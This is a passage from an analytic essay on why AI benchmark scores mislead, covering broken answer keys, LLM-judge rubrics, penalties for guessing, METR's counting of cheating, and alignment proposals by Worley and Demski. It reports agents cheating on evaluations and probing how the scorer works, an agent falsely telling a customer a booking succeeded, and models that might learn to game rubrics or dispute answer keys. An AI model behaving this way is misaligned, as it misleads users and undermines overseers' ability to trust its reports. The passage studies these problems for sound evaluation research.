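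Companies also have an interest in the outcome, since a developer whose model failed a question would rather blame the question. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that anyone abused this. Epoch reports that scores rose across models after the correction but their ranking stayed similar, which is not what we'd expect if the review had favoured one developer. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, human engineers called more tasks broken than the AI agents did. But OpenAI organised both reviews, so an outside audit would be better evidence.

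### Rubrics based on known outcomes

Many tasks don't have a single right answer that a computer can look up. For example, if an AI agent handles a customer's request to change a flight, a developer may ask another language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent succeeded. The judge follows a rubric, a written list of what to look for. As the last section described, such judges can accept empty answers during training. In evaluation, the more common danger is that an agent fails but convincingly reports success.

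Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to make a rubric harder to fool by basing it on known outcomes. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which a program can check the final state of the company's database to determine which attempts succeeded.

1. A small language model judged a set of attempts using a general-purpose rubric.
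2. The researchers showed a model the attempts that the judge had got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and asked it to write a better rubric.
3. They repeated this many times and kept the rubric whose verdicts agreed best with the outcomes of 26 other attempts.
4. They froze that rubric and tested it on 62 new attempts, without giving the judge access to the database.

The new rubric tells the judge to check, among other things, that the agent verified the order and that its tools didn't report errors. In one test case, the booking system returned the message "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. The judge accepted this under the general rubric but rejected it under the new one.

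Of the 52 attempts that had actually failed, the judge passed 9 with the general rubric and 6 with the new one. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many. The difference rests on three cases, all favouring the new rubric, but three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge passed 23 of 47 failed attempts with the general rubric and 22 with the new one.

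The judge also recognised only 2 of the 10 successful attempts, whichever rubric it used. With the new rubric it passed 8 attempts, including those 2. An attempt picked at random from the set had a 16% chance of having succeeded, and a pass under the new rubric raised that only to 25%. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a better one might do much better with the same rubric.

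Quinn and colleagues argue that basing a rubric on outcomes helps it resist Goodhart's law. Their experiment shows that known outcomes can reveal which signs of success a judge had trusted too much, but it doesn't test the rubric's resistance, because nobody trained the agents to satisfy it. If developers then reward agents for satisfying the rubric, the agents may learn to describe verifying an order as fluently as they used to describe booking the flight. The developers would have to compare the judge's verdicts with the database again, which they can't do for tasks that need a judge because no such record exists.

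### Grading that rewards guessing

Even with a perfect answer key and a perfect grader, a benchmark can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. The instructions for FrontierMath specify this scoring, but its designers limited the gain from guessing by often using answers that are huge numbers nobody would hit by luck. Many other benchmarks use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where guesses are more likely to be right.

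Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers who want their models to rank highly therefore have a reason to train them never to say "I don't know".

They propose telling the model in advance that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

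*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.6 points at 60%.

Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary grading, the second wins by 70 points to 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the second scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the first still scores 60.

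OpenAI published a real comparison of this sort alongside the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The scores in the last column are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Ordinary score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

On the ordinary measure, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, a model that left every question blank would outscore both. But neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so neither had an incentive to leave questions blank.

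The Brier score rewards a forecaster for reporting her exact confidence, while this rule reveals only whether her confidence exceeds *t*. But the rule suits questions that call for an answer rather than a probability, and a developer can set *t* according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. The threshold can be low for a chatbot that suggests films but must be high for one that recommends doses of medicine. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on the arithmetic and their survey. They didn't test whether changing the grading makes models more honest, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

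Penalties also make errors in the answer key more harmful. Suppose every error in the original FrontierMath had caused the key to reject the correct answer. A flawless mathematician who couldn't tell which problems were faulty would then have a 58% chance of agreeing with the key on each problem. With a confidence threshold of 75%, she would do best to leave the whole exam blank. Benchmark designers should therefore check the key before penalizing wrong answers.

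### How to count cheating

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating meant getting a passing mark by a route the designers had meant to rule out.

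An invented example shows why the choice can matter so much. Suppose a model tries ten very long tasks, completes two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the five cheating attempts are left out. The curve will cross 50% at a much greater task length if the model seems to succeed at 70% of the longest tasks. Since METR had few tasks that long, the crossing point could then lie far beyond anything it had tested. METR warned that the figures weren't robust.

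Each way of counting assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work, but a capable student may copy an answer just to save time. Counting it as success assumes the model could have done the work. Leaving the attempts out assumes the model would do as well on the tasks where it cheats as on the others, though it may well cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. METR could get better evidence by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again, as long as the model didn't find another loophole.

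Models sometimes focus on how they are scored. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists who design intelligence or personality tests say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test with long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. About half had vague or contested definitions of the things they measured, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Only 16% used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance.

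The review also describes benchmarks that mix one ability with another. Correcting errors in the answer key doesn't fix this problem. If a logic puzzle requires an answer in a complicated format, a model that solves it may still be marked wrong for misplacing a bracket. FrontierMath has a similar limitation because it needs answers that a computer can check. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, competitions that ask for a number usually require different skills from those that ask for a proof, and mathematicians mostly produce proofs.

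In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task.

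Both scores may be correct because they measure different things. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions. A company that wants to know what the model could do in a finished product would learn more from the other score. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, and the foundation said that it wasn't claiming Astra had human-like general intelligence. Nobody disputed how many environments the model had solved, but nobody can tell from that number whether to credit the model or the software around it, or whether that distinction matters.

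Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They use the audit of SWE-bench Verified to argue that benchmark scores are not evidence against this claim. They also cite Goodhart's law and describe research on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots' answers, where some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average.

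Landgrebe and Smith are right that contamination is hard to rule out, and that this weakens the inference from a score to an ability. But the audits don't support a general conclusion that the scores are too high. OpenAI mainly found tests that reject correct programs, which make models look worse than they are, and scores on FrontierMath went up after Epoch corrected it. Landgrebe and Smith also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, while granting that Pro's tasks are harder. Eight months later the best score on Pro was 80.3%. Some of that rise may come from memorised or copied solutions, but the low early scores on Pro were a poor guide to how models would soon perform on it.

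### Which mistakes to prefer

When a standard is bound to produce some errors, its designers can choose which kind it produces more often. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies this to alignment research, which aims to make powerful AI systems act in line with human interests. He thinks the problem of the criterion leaves everyone with some unproven assumptions whose likelihood nobody can reliably judge, so he proposes making as few as possible and choosing them by what happens if they are wrong. He prefers assumptions that lead to more missed solutions and fewer false ones, because rejecting a method that works would cause some delay, while accepting one that fails could end in catastrophe.

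One of the two cases Worley works through is whether objective moral facts exist. An AI system built to assume that they do might adopt some rule as a moral fact and impose it against everybody's wishes, while a system built to assume that they don't would miss any that exist. Worley recommends a system that stays undecided, because it can adjust in either case.

The other case is whether advanced AI systems will have minds. Methods that act on a system's algorithms and behaviour should work whether or not it has a mind, but methods that appeal to its understanding would fail without one. Under Worley's rule, researchers should therefore assume that it has no mind. But he then argues that methods based on algorithms and behaviour optimize a proxy for human values, so Goodhart's law makes them very unlikely to succeed. He therefore recommends assuming that the system has a mind, even though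 that assumption is riskier.

Worley's rule decides only one of his own two cases. His reason for overruling it is also stronger than the mathematics of selection supports, because when errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to merit, a harder search still finds something better. More fundamentally, judging which assumption would lead to fewer disasters requires knowing a good deal about the world, so his method moves the problem of the criterion from the assumptions to their consequences. That can still be progress, because people who can't agree on whether an assumption is false sometimes agree about what would happen if it were.

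The formula of Kalai and colleagues makes the preference precise. If the harm from accepting a bad method is 3 times the benefit from accepting a good one, we should accept a method only when we are more than 75% confident that it is good. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, we need to be 99.9% confident. Suppose half of all proposed methods are good and a test passes 90% of the good ones. For a pass to justify 99.9% confidence, the test must pass no more than about one in 1,100 bad methods. Benchmarks with faults in 16% to 42% of their questions are far too unreliable for that.

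"Prefer missed solutions" is also ambiguous advice for benchmark designers. If a high score is supposed to show that a model can do useful work, a strict test errs on the side of caution. But OpenAI also uses programming benchmarks to judge whether a model is becoming dangerous, and strictness is risky for that purpose because rejecting correct programs makes a capable model look harmless. Quinn and colleagues assume that wrongly failing an agent leads only to a retry, which is true for a customer-service agent but false for an agent being tested for its ability to break into computers. Designers have to decide which claim the score will support before they can tell which errors are safer.

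### Learning a standard when no feedback is final

Abram Demski, who separated the problem of the criterion into several problems, has also proposed a way for AI systems to learn standards that nobody can state perfectly. Most training treats either the labels that people supply or the formula that turns them into a score as beyond question. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he argues that people give useful but fallible feedback at every one of these levels, so a system should treat all of it as evidence that could be wrong.

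His main example is language. Children learn correct grammar from adults who make grammatical mistakes and often give the wrong explanation when they correct somebody. Usage can still be wrong, and a careful speaker can end up with better grammar than the people who taught her.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified followed a similar pattern. Models' programs were rejected if they failed the hidden tests, six engineers rejected some of the tests, and another team could overrule the engineers. Nobody treated any of these verdicts as certain, but the audit still produced a better account of which tasks were sound. Demski wants an AI system to learn in this way, working out how to grade answers, how to judge a method of grading, and so on upwards. Since the levels never end, nobody can give feedback on all of them, so what the system learns at one level has to inform the others.

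Demski's proposal is a research agenda without a working method. It also faces the coherentist's difficulty with selection pressure. If every level is open to revision, a model that gives a wrong answer can gain by persuading people that the answer key is wrong, or that their way of checking the key is. An ordinary exam avoids this because pupils can't dispute the answer key. A system that learned as Demski suggests would need to learn which sources gain nothing from their corrections, and give those corrections more weight.

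### Whether better tests are enough

Someone could reply that all of this overcomplicates the problem of bad exam questions. Nobody needed a theory of knowledge to see that a test shouldn't depend on an unstated function name. Engineers found the faults by reading the tasks, and mathematicians repaired the FrontierMath answer key by redoing the mathematics. OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing, instead of collecting them from projects that had other purposes. Designers can fix the other faults in equally ordinary ways, by penalising wrong answers, closing loopholes, publishing the harness with the score, and defining the ability before they test for it.

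That reply is correct for most of the cases in this section. The benchmarks failed because nobody had checked them carefully enough, and more careful checking improved them. A sceptic could still ask how the engineers know their verdicts are right, as she could about any judgement.

The reply is weaker on how anyone knows when the repairs are finished. Three engineers approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro about five months before it called 30% of the tasks broken. Epoch's estimate of its own errors was too low by a factor of six. In each case competent people believed their answer key was sound, and their confidence was a poor criterion. The repairs also relied on people who could settle the disputed questions. If a model and the key disagreed on a problem that no mathematician can solve, no one could tell which was right.

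A benchmark's designers could measure how well their reviewers find errors by planting some in the answer key. Suppose they plant 60 errors, and the reviewers find 45 of them along with 90 genuine ones. The reviewers have caught 75% of the planted errors, so there were probably about 120 genuine errors, and about 30 remain. The designers know what they planted, so they can make this estimate without knowing the right answer to every question. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, and people can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of.
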